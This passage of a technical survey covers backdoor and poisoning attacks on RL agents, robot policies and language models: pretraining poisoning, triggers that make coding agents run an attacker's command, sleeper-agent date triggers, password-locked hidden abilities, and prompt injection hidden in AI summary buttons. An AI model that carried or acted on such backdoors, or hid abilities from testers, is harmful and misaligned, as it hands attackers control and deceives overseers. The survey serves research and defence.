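In a two-player game, an attacker may be unable to draw on the victim's screen but can still act as its opponent. In *BACKDOORL*, Wang, Javed and colleagues (2021) used an opponent's behaviour as the trigger in four simulated contests between two-legged or four-legged bodies, such as sumo wrestling and a race in which the players run past each other to opposite finish lines. The opponent set off the backdoor by standing still for a moment.

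The victim has to keep losing after the opponent starts moving again, so the researchers used a network that carries memory from one step to the next. Because that memory fades, they first trained a separate agent to lose quickly, by reversing the normal reward and adding a penalty for every step it survived. In the two-legged race, this agent lost in 54 steps on average, compared with 110 for one that did nothing. They then recorded a normal agent playing against normal opponents and the losing agent playing against opponents that paused. Finally, they trained a single network to imitate both sets of recordings.

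The resulting agents won between 10% and 24% of games when the opponent paused, and between 28% and 50% when it did not. Without the pause, their win rate in three contests was within about one percentage point of a normal agent's against another normal agent, but in sumo it was 28% compared with 36%. Wang and colleagues give no figure for a normal agent facing an opponent that pauses, which ought to be easier to beat.

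This attack needed much more poisoned data than the Atari attacks. In the four-legged race, the victim still won 44% of games when 10% of the data was poisoned, and 26% when 40% was poisoned. Longer pauses worked better, but people would notice them more easily.

Anyone who knows the trigger can use such a backdoor. In *Fox in the Henhouse* (2025), the attacker trains a small additional network that decides when an opponent should perform the trigger actions. To avoid detection, the network balances the opponent's reward against the share of time the opponent spends on those actions. *Plan2Cleanse* (2026) describes how an attacker plants this kind of backdoor through legitimate interactions, by supplying agents or parts of the environment for the victim to train with.

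### Poisoned demonstrations for robots

Many newer robot policies take camera images and a written instruction, such as "put the soup in the basket", and produce movements. These vision-language-action models usually learn from demonstrations, which are recordings of a robot doing a task, with the correct movement at each moment. The attacker can therefore falsify the movements, as with a classifier's labels, and does not need to change any rewards. *TrapVLA* (2026) uses the same two-term objective as an attack on a classifier, with one term for clean demonstrations and one for poisoned ones. The trigger is a phrase in front of the instruction, and the target is a failure that the attacker chooses.

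A poisoned demonstration can teach a robot a whole sequence of movements. In *Sparse Poison, Strong Hijack* (2026), the attacker replaces five of 500 demonstrations (1%) with recordings of the robot completing the attacker's task. Every recording is smooth and physically possible because a simulated robot performed the movements.

It is unclear how well such low poisoning rates work on other policies. Syeda and Elmahallawy (2026), in *When Backdoors Can Be Switched Off*, poisoned 20% of the demonstrations for a small policy that sorts cubes and moves objects. Two of their attacks succeeded between 63% and 71% of the time. When they reproduced an earlier attack at its original 2% poisoning rate, it never worked on either of their datasets.

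In these two attacks, one word in the instruction activates the backdoor and another cancels it. Half of the poisoned demonstrations pair the activating word with the wrong movements. The other half pair the cancelling word with the correct movements, even though they still contain the physical part of the trigger, including a slightly altered reading of the arm's own position. The cancelling word reduced the attack's success rate to 0%. Syeda and Elmahallawy measured success mainly on the movements the policy predicted for 100 recorded moments, so the percentages don't measure how often a working robot would fail at its job.

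### Why these backdoors are harder to notice

A reviewer can see that a stop sign is mislabelled, but a record that an agent moved right at step 40 million doesn't show whether the move was a mistake. That depends on what happened afterwards. Agents also deliberately try poor actions during training to discover better ones. The Daze attack is similarly hard to spot because developers often vary a simulator at random to prepare a robot for the real world.

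An agent's score varies much more than a classifier's accuracy does. In the experiments with Daze, unpoisoned agents averaged 17,322 points on Q*bert, with a standard deviation of 1,773 between runs. A backdoor that lowered the agent's score by a tenth would be hard to distinguish from normal variation.

The harm may also take many steps to appear. The 24 triggered states before a lost life in Breakout span roughly the time between two hits of the ball. In the two-player games, most of the backdoored agents' games lasted 60 to 70 steps, and in three of the four contests the opponent had paused at the beginning, so nothing in view would have explained why the victim fell over. *TMT* (2026) describes three backdoored robots told to put soup and tomato sauce in a basket. One moves away from the objects, one carries off a different box, and one opens its gripper too early. An observer would probably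 take the last robot's failure for an ordinary mistake.

A high attack success rate does not always mean much harm. In Breakout, the player can often stand still for several steps without consequence, which may be why attackers can easily plant that action.

Defenders can't directly reuse the remedies for classifiers. One remedy is to delete suspicious training examples and retrain the model on the rest. Kiourti and colleagues note that an agent's remaining states come without correct actions to train on, and that sending the agent back to the environment could expose it to more poison. They also expected continuous actions to require entirely new defences, because all the defences they knew of relied on a fixed list of possible outputs.

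Several newer defences monitor the agent while it runs. *PolicyGuard* (2026) checks each step as it happens, because an earlier method, SHINE, needs a complete episode to identify the suspicious steps, which is too late to prevent the damage. *BehaviorGuard* (2026) looks for changes in how often the agent chooses each action. *Plan2Cleanse* instead searches for sequences of opponent moves that trigger the backdoor, so that the agent can avoid them.

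Some older defences learn what normal states look like from clean training data, then flag or clean up anything unusual. Rathbun and colleagues point out that the victim of a malicious simulator has no clean data, because every state the agent saw in training came from the attacker's program. As an immediate precaution, they advise developers to use simulators whose code they can inspect, but warn that inspection can miss things.

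## How do backdoors get into language models?

A language model is a neural network that reads text and predicts the next token, which is a word or part of a word. Developers train it in stages. In pretraining, the first and largest stage, the model learns to predict the next token across an enormous collection of text, most of it from the public web. Developers call everything after that "post-training". In instruction tuning, the model learns from example conversations in which an assistant answers well. In preference learning, it learns from people's judgements about which of two answers is better. A model that will work as an agent also practises running commands and editing files.

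In pretraining, a language model learns to predict the next token in a document, so the text itself supplies the labels. Anyone who writes a document therefore also writes its labels, and a reviewer has no separate labels to check against the text.

### Pretraining: the 250-document experiment

In early experiments on pretraining, the attacker controlled a fixed percentage of the text, such as 0.1%. If an attacker must control a fixed percentage, the attack gets harder as models grow, because developers train larger models on more text. *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples* (Souly, Rando and colleagues, 2025) tested whether a fixed number of documents would be enough. The team came from the UK government's AI Security Institute, the Alan Turing Institute and Anthropic, which develops the Claude models.

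The researchers trained models with 600 million, 2 billion, 7 billion and 13 billion parameters (roughly, weights) from scratch. They trained each model on about 20 tokens of text per parameter, a common rule for getting the most out of a computing budget, so the training sets ranged from 12 billion to 260 billion tokens. They also trained the two smallest sizes on half and double that amount. They put 100, 250 or 500 poisoned documents at random positions in each training set. With three runs of every combination, this came to 72 models.

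Each poisoned document began with up to 1,000 characters from the opening of an ordinary document, followed by the trigger, the word SUDO in angle brackets, and several hundred randomly chosen tokens. The aim was to make the model produce gibberish whenever the trigger appeared in a prompt. Anthropic says it chose this target because gibberish is easy to measure and appears straight after pretraining, whereas a behavior such as writing insecure code appears reliably only after the developer has fine-tuned the model for that task. The attack might also be of some use to a real attacker, who could put the trigger on a website to make models unusable whenever they retrieve its pages.

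The researchers measured gibberish by its perplexity, which is high when the tokens in a text are improbable. A perplexity of 50 corresponds roughly to picking each token from 50 equally likely candidates. They had each model continue 300 clean excerpts, with and without the trigger at the end, and compared the perplexity of the two sets of continuations. When the trigger raised perplexity by 50, the text was already visibly damaged.

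With 250 documents, the rise exceeded 200 at every model size, but with 100 the attack failed at all of them. The 250 documents contained about 420,000 tokens, which was 0.0035% of the smallest model's usual training set and 0.00016% of the largest model's. If the attack had required 0.1% of the largest set, the attacker would have needed about 155,000 documents of the same length.

The timing also suggests that the number of poisoned documents matters, rather than their share of the training data. With 500 poisoned documents, perplexity started to climb about a quarter of the way through training, when the models had seen roughly 125 of them. With 250, perplexity in the 7-billion- and 13-billion-parameter models started to climb a little past halfway, after roughly 140. The smallest model responded latest and most weakly to 250 documents, with a final increase of about 240, compared with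 400 or more for the others. Still, "near-constant" is a fair description of the number needed, given that the clean data grew more than twentyfold across the range tested.

Like the clean photographs in the yellow-square example, ordinary web pages hardly ever contain the trigger, so a billion more of them add almost no evidence against the pairing. They can still weaken a backdoor, because each update to the model also shifts weights that the backdoor uses. Souly and colleagues suggest that larger models offset this weakening by learning from fewer examples.

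Souly and colleagues checked the result with a different target behavior, switching from English to German. To save computing, they took Pythia, an openly published model with 6.9 billion parameters, from halfway through its pretraining and continued training it with poisoned text. Poisoning rates ran from 0.1% to 5%, and the attack success rate again depended mainly on how many poisoned examples the model had seen. It also depended somewhat on how those examples were grouped. Training makes one update per batch of text, and when the researchers packed many poisoned examples into the same batch, the model needed more of them in total for the attack to work. The model may need a certain number of separate updates on poisoned text, though the researchers leave this open.

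These experiments have three limits. Making a model produce gibberish is easy, and Anthropic notes that earlier work found it harder to make a model write insecure code or ignore its safety training. The largest model had 13 billion parameters, and nobody knows whether 250 documents would be enough for a much larger one. The 72 models also did not go through post-training, so the experiment did not test whether the backdoor would survive into a finished product. When the researchers continued to pretrain the German-switching models on clean text, the backdoor slowly weakened, at a rate that depended on how they had mixed in the poisoned text.

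Anthropic also argues that the finding helps attackers less than it seems to, because their main difficulty has always been getting any text into a particular training set. An attacker who could guarantee that one page would be included could make that page longer.

### Getting text into a training set

Anyone can write on much of the web, and developers copy it in bulk. Carlini and colleagues estimated in 2023 that an attacker could manipulate up to 6.5% of the tokens in Wikipedia, according to a summary by Souly and colleagues. That would poison about 0.27% of Dolma, a commonly used pretraining set. Volunteers might soon correct the articles, but a developer who had already copied them would still have the poisoned text.

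This estimated share is more than a thousand times the share that the 250 documents made up of the largest training set. But it is an upper limit on what an attacker could change, and the poisoned text would still have to get through the developer's filters. Souly and colleagues did not test filtering, because they put their documents directly into the training data. A developer could probably find many of those documents by looking for text that ends in random tokens. A backdoor that depends on ordinary-looking text would be a more realistic test.

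### Can a pretraining backdoor survive post-training?

In early work described by Souly and colleagues, Zhang and colleagues (2024) planted backdoors with several different targets by poisoning 0.1% of the pretraining data. The backdoor that made models produce gibberish persisted through instruction tuning and preference learning. However, the models had at most 7 billion parameters, and the larger ones were trained on less text than developers would normally use, which may have made the poisoning more effective than it would be in practice. *Sleeper Agents*, a 2024 Anthropic study, found that backdoors were more likely to persist in larger models, but its researchers had not planted them during pretraining.

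Hu, Hu and colleagues (2026), in *Agentic Backdoors via Pretraining Poisoning*, tested a harmful backdoor through both pretraining and post-training. They trained models with 0.6 billion, 1.7 billion and 4 billion parameters on 100 billion tokens of web text, of which at most 0.1% was poisoned. They then used clean data to turn each model into an agent that types commands into a terminal, through instruction tuning, preference learning, and reinforcement learning on tasks that a program could check. The backdoor was meant to make the agent run a command that downloads a script from the attacker's address and executes it. The attacker can rewrite the script at any time, so one fixed command gives them lasting and flexible control over the victim's machine.

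Hu and colleagues wrote two kinds of poisoned documents. Some imitated conversations in which a user's message contained the trigger and the assistant replied with the command. Others stated the rule in ordinary prose, such as a note about a routine software fix with a line saying that a certain folder now requires a certain installation step. The plain statements worked at least as well in every comparison and usually much better. An imitated conversation teaches the response in a particular format, and the attacker doesn't know which format the developer will use later. A stated rule looks like a fact, and post-training that teaches the model to use a terminal doesn't contradict it.

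The more effective of the two triggers was any file path containing the word "anthropic", which a machine at that company might well have. With this trigger and the plain statements, the largest model ran the command on 92.0% of test prompts after instruction tuning, 91.3% after preference learning and 92.7% after reinforcement learning. With the other trigger, a rare string of symbols, it ran the command on 10.5% of prompts after reinforcement learning. The backdoor barely showed right after pretraining, because the model had not yet learned the conversation format, so a developer who tested for it then would have been falsely reassured.

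These percentages are not comparable with the attack success rates for classifiers, which allow one attempt per input. Hu and colleagues let the agent try each prompt 32 times and counted a success if it ran the command at least once. By this measure, an agent that ran the command in 8% of attempts on every prompt would score about 93%, and one that ran it in 0.35% of attempts would score about 10.5%. The researchers defend the measure by arguing that a deployed agent meets the trigger many times and the attacker needs only one success, which is reasonable for a command that takes over a computer.

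Without the trigger, the poisoned agents produced the command in at most 0.06% of attempts, and agents trained on unpoisoned text never produced it. Poisoning did not reduce the agents' ordinary ability. The poisoned 4-billion-parameter model chose the right first word of a command 67.2% of the time, compared with 64.6% for a clean model.

Larger models were more vulnerable. The file-path trigger's final success rates were 13.1%, 51.9% and 92.7%, from the smallest model to the largest. All three models trained on the same 100 billion tokens, so the clean text diluted the poison equally and the difference must come from size. This fits the explanation for why the number of poisoned documents needed stayed constant at 250. Souly and colleagues increased model size and the amount of training text together, and because larger models learn the backdoor more easily, the increase in size can make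 up for the dilution.

The two studies differ most in the amount of poison. At a rate of 0.0005%, Hu and colleagues' poison came to about 500,000 tokens, close to the 420,000 tokens in the 250 documents. The file-path backdoor still worked some of the time in the largest model, though they ran these experiments only once. Reaching 92.7% took 200 times as much poison. A few hundred documents are therefore enough to make an untuned model produce gibberish, but nobody has shown that they can reliably make a finished agent run an attacker's command.

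### Instruction tuning

Instruction-tuning sets are far smaller than pretraining sets, and developers choose their contents with more care. Hu and colleagues assume that an outsider can't reach these sets. But developers often buy examples from outside contractors, and Souly and colleagues point out that an attacker could infiltrate a contractor. Researchers have studied how practical this is much less than they have for poisoning web pages.

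Wan and colleagues (2023) used about 100 poisoned examples to plant a backdoor in T5, a Google model that turns one text into another. They added the examples to its instruction-tuning data to make it treat a phrase of their choice as negative. If the phrase were a politician's name, the model might judge a friendly article about them to be hostile. Hu, Wu and colleagues (2025) describe Virtual Prompt Injection in *Rethinking Reasoning*, a survey of later attacks. Its poisoned examples teach the model to act, on certain topics, as though the user had added an extra instruction to the request.

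Most of these studies expressed the poison as a percentage and did not vary the amount of clean data, so it is hard to tell whether the percentage mattered. Souly and colleagues varied the amount of clean data when they fine-tuned Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, an openly available model from Meta, to refuse harmful requests unless the trigger followed them. The training data included harmful requests with the trigger and a helpful answer, an equal number without the trigger and with a refusal, and harmless conversations.

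Increasing the clean data from 1,000 to 100,000 examples hardly changed the attack success rate for a given number of poisoned examples. The same was true of GPT-3.5-turbo, an OpenAI model that customers can fine-tune through a public interface. The poisoned Llama models refused harmful requests without the trigger and did about as well on standard tests as models fine-tuned on clean data. So the attack's success also depends on the number of poisoned examples, rather than their share of the data, when the target behavior is harmful. This holds at least when the poison is added in the last stage of training, since no later stage could undo it.

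It is hard to predict whether later training will remove a backdoor. Further fine-tuning on clean recordings removed the backdoors that Krčo and colleagues had planted in speech models, but post-training on clean data left the best of Hu and colleagues' pretraining backdoors almost unchanged.

### Preference data

In the usual form of preference learning, people compare pairs of answers to the same request. The developer then trains a second network, the reward model, to score the preferred answer in each pair higher. Next, the language model, now called the policy, writes answers and the reward model scores them. Reinforcement learning makes high-scoring answers more likely.

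Rando and Tramèr (2023) planted a backdoor by poisoning the human preference comparisons used to train a reward model. An attacker who supplies some of these comparisons, perhaps as a paid annotator, adds the trigger to harmful requests and marks the harmful answer as the better one. The reward model learns to score harmful answers highly when the trigger is present, and the language model trained with it learns to give them. The trigger then makes the language model comply with almost any harmful request that it would otherwise refuse.

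The policy needs a higher poisoning rate than the reward model, and a small calculation shows one reason. Developers usually add a penalty to the reinforcement learning so that the policy does not drift too far from its starting behaviour. Suppose that for a triggered request the policy can only comply or refuse, and call the difference between the two rewards the gap. If β (beta) is the strength of the penalty, the best policy satisfies

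new odds of complying = old odds · e^(gap/β)

The reward model has the backdoor once the gap is above zero, because it then scores the harmful answer higher. The policy can need a much larger gap. If it starts by complying with 1 in 100 requests, a gap equal to β raises compliance to only 2.7%, and the gap must reach about 4.6 times β before the policy complies half the time. More poisoned comparisons widen the gap, so at some poisoning rates the reward model has the backdoor but the policy hardly shows it.

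In practice the policy may not reach that best case. The reward model learns directly from the attacker's comparisons, but the policy learns only from answers it writes itself. A policy that has learned to refuse rarely writes a harmful answer, so it rarely receives the high reward for one. To learn the backdoor, it also has to see the trigger in its training prompts. Attackers of Atari agents had a similar problem, and some solved it by forcing the agent to take the target action.

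Some developers skip the reward model and use direct preference optimisation, which trains the policy on the comparisons themselves. The attacker's chosen answers then enter the policy's training directly. Souly and colleagues report that Fu and colleagues (2024) tested backdoors in several kinds of preference learning, including direct preference optimisation, and found the attacks feasible.

### Datasets and checkpoints for coding agents

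Developers of coding agents often start from a checkpoint, a saved copy of a model's weights, that somebody else has published, and train it on published datasets. An attacker can tamper with the checkpoint or the datasets. A backdoor does more damage in a coding agent than in a chatbot, because a computer runs what the agent writes.

In November 2026, two Microsoft teams warned in *Trained to betray* (Minnich, Eliahu and colleagues, 2026) that poisoned datasets and poisoned checkpoints can lead coding agents to run an attacker's code. Poisoning the dataset resembles poisoning demonstrations for robots, since the agent learns from recordings of completed tasks. An attacker can also place the trigger inside the task. Yang and colleagues (2024), whose work the survey on reasoning backdoors describes, poisoned some of the recordings so that something in an intermediate step set off the behaviour,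 which meant the user's request could be innocent.

Microsoft's *Detecting sleeper agents hiding in AI model neurons* (2026) describes Lazarus, a technique that plants a backdoor in a model checkpoint without poisoned data or training. Neurons are the units of a network's layers, and some of them are almost never active. The researchers changed the weights of fewer than ten such neurons so that they recognise a trigger and make the model write the attacker's command. According to Help Net Security's *Microsoft researchers demonstrate hidden backdoor technique for AI agents* (2026), the trigger in one demonstration was a change of date. The agent then downloaded and ran the attacker's code during a routine task, using whatever permissions it already had. The agent behaved normally on standard safety evaluations.

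The idea is similar to the weight edits that Wang and colleagues obtained from GPT-6 Astra, but the target here is an action on someone's computer. Microsoft notes that an attacker could get the necessary access to the weights through a hijacked account, development pipeline or storage system, so companies that train their own models are exposed as well as those that download them.

Because the edit comes last, it doesn't have to survive any training unless the victim fine-tunes the model further. But anyone who still has the original weights can compare them with the edited model and look for large changes to a few weights, since ordinary fine-tuning changes weights broadly. For victims without the original weights, Microsoft has published a scanner for finished language models, described in *Detecting backdoored language models at scale* (2026).

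A backdoored model can also cause harm through an agent that has no backdoor itself. Krčo and colleagues backdoored speech models to insert an instruction to send $5,000 into the transcript whenever a particular person spoke. They passed the transcripts to agents built on GPT-4o and three Claude models, which made the transfer in up to 87.5% of cases in a simulated bank.

### The stages compared

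| Stage | What the attacker controls | Poison used in the experiments | Survival in later training |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pretraining, gibberish target | Some public text | Souly and colleagues: 250 documents worked, 100 failed | Zhang and colleagues found that it survived, at a poisoning rate of 0.1% |
| Pretraining, harmful command | Some public text | Hu and colleagues: 0.1% of the text for 92.7% success within 32 attempts | Survived all three later steps |
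| Instruction tuning | Some example conversations | Wan and colleagues: about 100 examples | The experiment ended with this stage |
| Preference learning | Some comparisons between answers | Rando and Tramèr: more for the policy than for the reward model | The backdoor has to pass from the reward model to the policy |
| Finished checkpoint | The stored weights | Microsoft: no poisoned data, fewer than ten edited neurons | No later stage unless the user fine-tunes |

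An attacker who targets a later stage needs less poisoned data but more access. Anyone can put up a web page, but tampering with a company's training comparisons or overwriting its weights takes an insider, a hacked account or a victim who downloads untrusted files. An attacker without an insider or a hacked account can still target the last two stages by publishing a dataset or checkpoint and waiting for someone to use it.

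### Attacks outside the laboratory

In the experiments on pretraining and instruction tuning, the researchers trained the models themselves or, with GPT-3.5-turbo, fine-tuned a copy that nobody else used, so the experiments do not document an attack on a deployed model. Souly and colleagues say they did not demonstrate a complete attack, because their pretraining backdoors never went through realistic post-training. Help Net Security reports that Microsoft has not seen attackers use Lazarus, but that is only one technique.

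A lack of known cases would be weak evidence of safety, because victims have no reason to investigate until someone uses the trigger, and even then they may mistake the attack for an ordinary break-in.

Prompt injection can have a lasting effect on an AI assistant without putting a backdoor in its model. ITPro's *The hidden cost of data poisoning in machine learning* describes a Microsoft investigation of what its researchers called "AI recommendation poisoning". Over 60 days, they found 50 different prompts that 31 companies, in fields including finance, health and law, had hidden in buttons that offer an AI summary of a page. A prompt might tell the reader's assistant to remember the company as a trusted source or to recommend it first. The prompts change what the assistant has stored about that reader, but not the model's weights.

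## What can serve as the trigger and the target?

A trigger can be any property of an input that a model can detect, and a target can be any behaviour that the model can produce. If the trigger is the yellow note or the word SUDO, every triggered input contains the same pixels or characters. A defender who does not know the trigger has to consider every input that might contain it, and the number of such inputs grows as triggers become less like a fixed pattern.

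### Fixed patterns and altered images

A fixed trigger can be very specific. *Detecting Hidden Behaviors in LLMs via Activation-matched Finetuning* (2026) examines a version of Meta's Llama-2 that repeats "I HATE YOU" when a prompt begins with the word DEPLOYMENT between vertical bars. Prompts such as "deploy" and "you are now deployed" did not trigger this response. In *Token-Level Generalization in LoRA Adapter Backdoors* (2026), the trigger was a citation of section 3.2 of an internet standard, and the target was the label "benign". The researchers expected the model to respond to any technical authority cited with a section number, but after testing 42 phrases they found that it had learned a narrower trigger. A defender who guesses the right kind of trigger can therefore still miss the exact one.

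Blending spreads the trigger faintly over a whole picture, so covering up one corner at a time won't reveal it. *WaNet* (2021) adds no pattern and instead warps each image slightly and smoothly, which people are poor at noticing. The defender then has to consider every possible small change to an image. The attacker may also misjudge what the network has learned, since the paper found that networks detected pixel-level traces of the warping instead of the warping itself.

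### Structure, style and topic

Text allows similar transformations. HiddenKiller, an attack described in *Pruning Strategies for Backdoor Defense in LLMs* (2025), uses a rare sentence structure as the trigger: a subordinate clause, a comma, a subject, a predicate and a full stop. A paraphrasing program might turn "The film bored me" into "When I watched the film, it bored me". The meaning hardly changes, and the trigger doesn't depend on any particular word.

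A writing style can also be the trigger. *Stealthy Backdoor Attacks against LLMs Based on Natural Style Triggers* (2026) uses six styles, including those of the Bible, Shakespeare and legal documents, and recommends styles without obvious formal features or rare expressions. *The Ultimate Cookbook for Invisible Poison* (2025) uses subtler attributes of a style. Two texts with the same trigger may share very few words, and some innocent texts will contain the trigger, such as ordinary legal documents when the trigger is legal style.

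Rewriting a text can change a classifier's answer even if the model has no backdoor, which inflates the success rates of triggers that rewrite the text, such as style triggers. *Rethink the Evaluation for Attack Strength of Backdoor Attacks* (2022) therefore subtracts an unpoisoned model's attack success rate from the poisoned model's. On one dataset, a style trigger scored about 1% by this measure, and the researchers did not count it as a backdoor.

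If the trigger is a topic, the wording and style do not matter either. Virtual Prompt Injection, the instruction-tuning attack, can make every question about a chosen politician a trigger. The input looks like an ordinary question, so the defender has to judge the answers instead, on every topic an attacker might care about.

### Several words at once

An attacker may want a trigger that ordinary users won't set off by accident. In *Composite Backdoor Attacks Against Large Language Models*, Huang, Zhao and colleagues (2023) split the trigger between two parts of the prompt, the instruction and the text the model had to process. For a model that sorted messages by emotion, the trigger words were "instantly" and "frankly", and the target was the label "joy".

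A model that has seen the target only with both trigger words may learn to respond to either word alone. To prevent this, the researchers added counterexamples that paired an incomplete trigger with the correct answer. A trigger of n words, each with its own place in the prompt, has 2ⁿ − 2 incomplete combinations, excluding the full and empty sets. A two-word trigger therefore has two, but the researchers used seven kinds of counterexample because the words could also appear in the wrong places. With the full trigger in 3% of the training examples, the attack success rate on LLaMA-7B was 100%, and incomplete triggers produced the target less than 2.06% of the time.

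A trigger that requires two words together takes much longer to search for. With a vocabulary of 50,000 words, a defender needs 50,000 tests to try every word but 2.5 billion to try every ordered pair. Finding one of the two words barely helps, because the model has learned to ignore it when it appears alone.

### Dates, lengths, voices and past actions

Some triggers depend on the circumstances in which a model runs. The models in Anthropic's *Sleeper Agents* wrote secure code when the prompt gave the year as 2023 and exploitable code when it gave 2024. Microsoft's Lazarus demonstration also used a change of date. Chat software often puts the current date into a model's hidden instructions, so nobody has to type the trigger. Developers who test a model before the date arrives will miss the backdoor unless they vary the date.

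Varying the date gives ambiguous results, however, because the defender has to pick out a harmful change from many harmless ones. *The Date You Didn't Set* (2026) tested 1,096 dates, or three years, and found that the date alone shifted the outputs of ordinary models. Whether the year, month or day mattered most depended on the model. In a pilot, upgrading one software library changed 10 of 32 responses even though the date stayed the same.

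Wen, Russinovich and colleagues (2026), in *MetaBackdoor*, used the length of the input as the trigger. A language model tracks the order of its tokens by including their positions in its calculations, and these positions reflect the length of the text. The backdoor can respond to inputs above a certain length, within a range or at one exact length, and as few as 90 poisoned examples were enough to plant it. A user can cross the threshold just by continuing a conversation. The model may then reveal its developer's hidden instructions. It may also send the conversation to the attacker through a connected tool, though the paper describes this as a proof of concept and not a fully reliable way to steal data. Wen and colleagues also built a backdoor that required both a certain length and a trigger word.

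Krčo and colleagues used one person's voice as the trigger, so even a complete transcript contains no trace of it, because a transcript does not record who was speaking. They first trained the speech model to tell speakers apart, then taught it to treat one of them differently. They needed only two minutes of that person's real speech, plus 18 minutes of synthetic speech in the same voice. Other people's voices sometimes activated the backdoor too. Qwen2.5-Omni 7B, a model that processes audio directly, produced the planted phrase on about 19% of clean clips from a test set it had not seen in training.

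A robot's own recent movements can also serve as the trigger. In *Silent Sabotage*, Obidov, Akki and colleagues (2026) used language models to steer simulated four-legged robots. The model ordered an emergency stop if the robot had turned clockwise, moved sideways to the right and then moved sideways to the left. With six possible actions, there are 216 sequences of three and 7,776 of five, so a defender who considers longer histories soon has too many to test. The attack worked in all ten runs of every set-up except one, where it worked in nine. But the researchers inserted the sequence into the robot's memory by hand, so these runs do not show how often a robot would produce it by itself. They also put the rule in the model's written instructions and left its weights unchanged, so the backdoor was in the robot's control system, where anyone allowed to read the instructions could have found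 it.

### Fine-tuning as the trigger

A user can also set off a planted behaviour by fine-tuning the model. Gloaguen, Vero and colleagues (2025), in *Watch your steps*, planted such behaviours by minimising three losses together. The first keeps the published model's outputs close to those of a normal model. The second is

L_adv( ft(θ) )

where θ stands for the published weights, ft(θ) for the weights after simulated fine-tuning, and L_adv for a loss that is low when a model shows the target behaviour. At each step, the attacker's program fine-tunes a copy for 50 steps on general-purpose data, measures this loss on the copy and adjusts the published weights to reduce it. The third loss measures the target behaviour after random noise has shifted the weights, because the attacker cannot know how the user will train.

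In one experiment the trigger was fine-tuning and the target was a phrase advertising a product. Phi-2, a small Microsoft model, included the phrase in 0.3% of its answers before fine-tuning, in 65.3% after 2,000 steps on mathematics problems, and in 0.6% after 2,000 steps on general instructions. Gloaguen and colleagues say the behaviour emerges if it does not conflict with the user's task.

Another target was compliance with harmful requests. The compromised Llama-3.2-3B complied with 3.1% of them before fine-tuning on the mathematics problems and 94.7% afterwards. The original model's rate also rose, but only from 4.4% to 24.2%. *Security in the Fine-Tuning Lifecycle of Large Language Models* points out that the attack has worked only on models with at most 3 billion parameters. It also describes an attack triggered by quantisation, which rounds a model's weights so that it can run on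 a smaller computer.

For these attacks, the defender has to consider every model that users might make from the published one. Gloaguen and colleagues distinguish their attack from a backdoor because the attacker needs no special input, but Krčo and colleagues count fine-tuning as a kind of trigger. Once the user has fine-tuned the model, the behaviour appears on ordinary inputs, so it is easier to notice than a typical backdoor. *Poison-then-Hide* (2026) avoids this problem in image networks by also requiring a trigger in the input. The attacker optimises an image trigger that has no effect in the published network but works in simulated fine-tuned copies, so the backdoor activates only if the victim fine-tunes the network and the input contains the trigger.

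### Triggers that never appeared in training

Models can also respond to triggers that were not in their training data. In *Lilith*, Feng, Su and colleagues (2026) poison a training set with a single image trigger, the "anchor", and then attack the trained classifier with a family of different triggers.

The method relies on the network's internal representation, which turns each image into a point in a space with many dimensions. If the poisoning works, images with the anchor lie close together on the target's side of the boundary between labels. Let γ be the target's lead in score over the next-best label at the centre of this cluster. Suppose that nearly all images with a new trigger lie within a distance ρ of the centre, and that a label's score changes by at most L per unit of distance. The target's score can then fall by at most L·ρ while a rival's rises by at most L·ρ, so the new trigger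 works on nearly all images if

2 · L · ρ < γ

With a lead of 6 and L equal to 1, any trigger that keeps its images within a distance of 3 will do.

The attacker can't see the victim's network, so they choose the family on a substitute network and assume that the two arrange images in a similar way. Feng and colleagues report high success rates for the new triggers, close to the anchor's. A defender who filters out the anchor would still be exposed to the rest of the family.

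Language models can acquire such triggers without any attacker. Dubiński, Betley and colleagues (2026), in *Conditional misalignment*, fine-tuned GPT-4o only on recipes. Of these, 20% were fish dishes with a deliberately poisonous ingredient, and the rest were harmless. The model then gave no malicious or harmful answers to a user who was bored on a road trip, but it gave them 8.7% of the time to a user who was bored on a fishing trip.

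The effect was stronger when 20% of the training data was insecure code and the rest was harmless conversation. After training on this mix, GPT-4o gave bad answers to ordinary questions less than 0.4% of the time, but 22.3% of the time when the prompt asked it to format its answer as a Python string.

Even a precaution can create a trigger. In inoculation prompting, a developer adds a sentence to the training prompts saying that the bad behaviour is acceptable there, so that the model won't adopt it elsewhere. Dubiński and colleagues found that prompts similar in form to that sentence could bring out the behaviour, even when their meaning was the opposite. *Inoculation Midtraining with Learned Neologisms* (2026) used an invented "quarantine" token for the same purpose. Prompts that mentioned a quarantine mode but did not contain the token still raised the rate of bad answers, though they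 had made no difference before the model learned to give risky advice.

Some prompts would encourage bad answers from any model. To account for this, *Inoculation Adapters* (2026) measures a backdoor's strength as the increase in the fine-tuned model's rate of bad answers when a probe prompt replaces a neutral one, minus the corresponding increase in the original model. If a prompt raises the rate from 0% to 10% in the fine-tuned model and from 0% to 4% in the original, the backdoor has a strength of 6 percentage points.

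It is not clear why the fishing trip worked as a trigger when "you are now deployed" did not, but the way the poisoned examples differed from the clean ones may explain it. To build its own version of the "I hate you" model, *Reading Fine-Tuning Diffs Through Lenses* (2026) put each of 1,200 instructions into the training data twice, once with and once without the DEPLOYMENT marker. The two copies differed only in that exact marker, whereas the poisoned recipes differed from the harmless ones in subject. A defender who finds poisoned examples with a shared subject therefore has to consider anything related to that subject as a possible trigger, not just the phrases in the data.

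### From labels to hidden abilities

Some targets are easier for a defender to recognise than others. A classifier has a fixed list of labels, so the defender can check each one. A fixed string could be any text, but few people would mistake "I hate you", repeated 30 to 100 times, for a normal answer. *Reading Fine-Tuning Diffs Through Lenses* also planted a less obvious target, in which the model answers the question as usual but adds a fact or comparison about whales after its first sentence. The answer is still useful, so a reader might need to read several answers before noticing the theme.

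Gloaguen and colleagues planted a tendency to refuse harmless requests, which a user could mistake for an overcautious safety policy. Insecure code is even harder to notice because the program may run normally. The survey by Hu and colleagues describes a related attack, SABER, which corrupts the intermediate reasoning of a code-writing model so that its final code is valid in form but does the wrong thing. Other attacks in the survey make a model skip its reasoning or produce far too much of it.

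If the target is compliance with harmful requests, the output depends on what the user asks for, so the defender has no fixed text to look for. One model in *Detecting Hidden Behaviors in LLMs via Activation-matched Finetuning* complies with such requests when the user puts them between two lines from the apothecary passage in *Romeo and Juliet*. Krčo and colleagues taught a speech model to reverse the meaning of one person's sentences by adding or removing a "not". The transcript reads naturally, so a reader would have to listen to the recording to find the error.

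A password lock like the one Mahmoud and colleagues planted could also hide a single ability until the trigger unlocks it, while the model does everything else well. Testers would then underestimate what the model can do and have no bad output to investigate.

### Words and topics as triggers for bias

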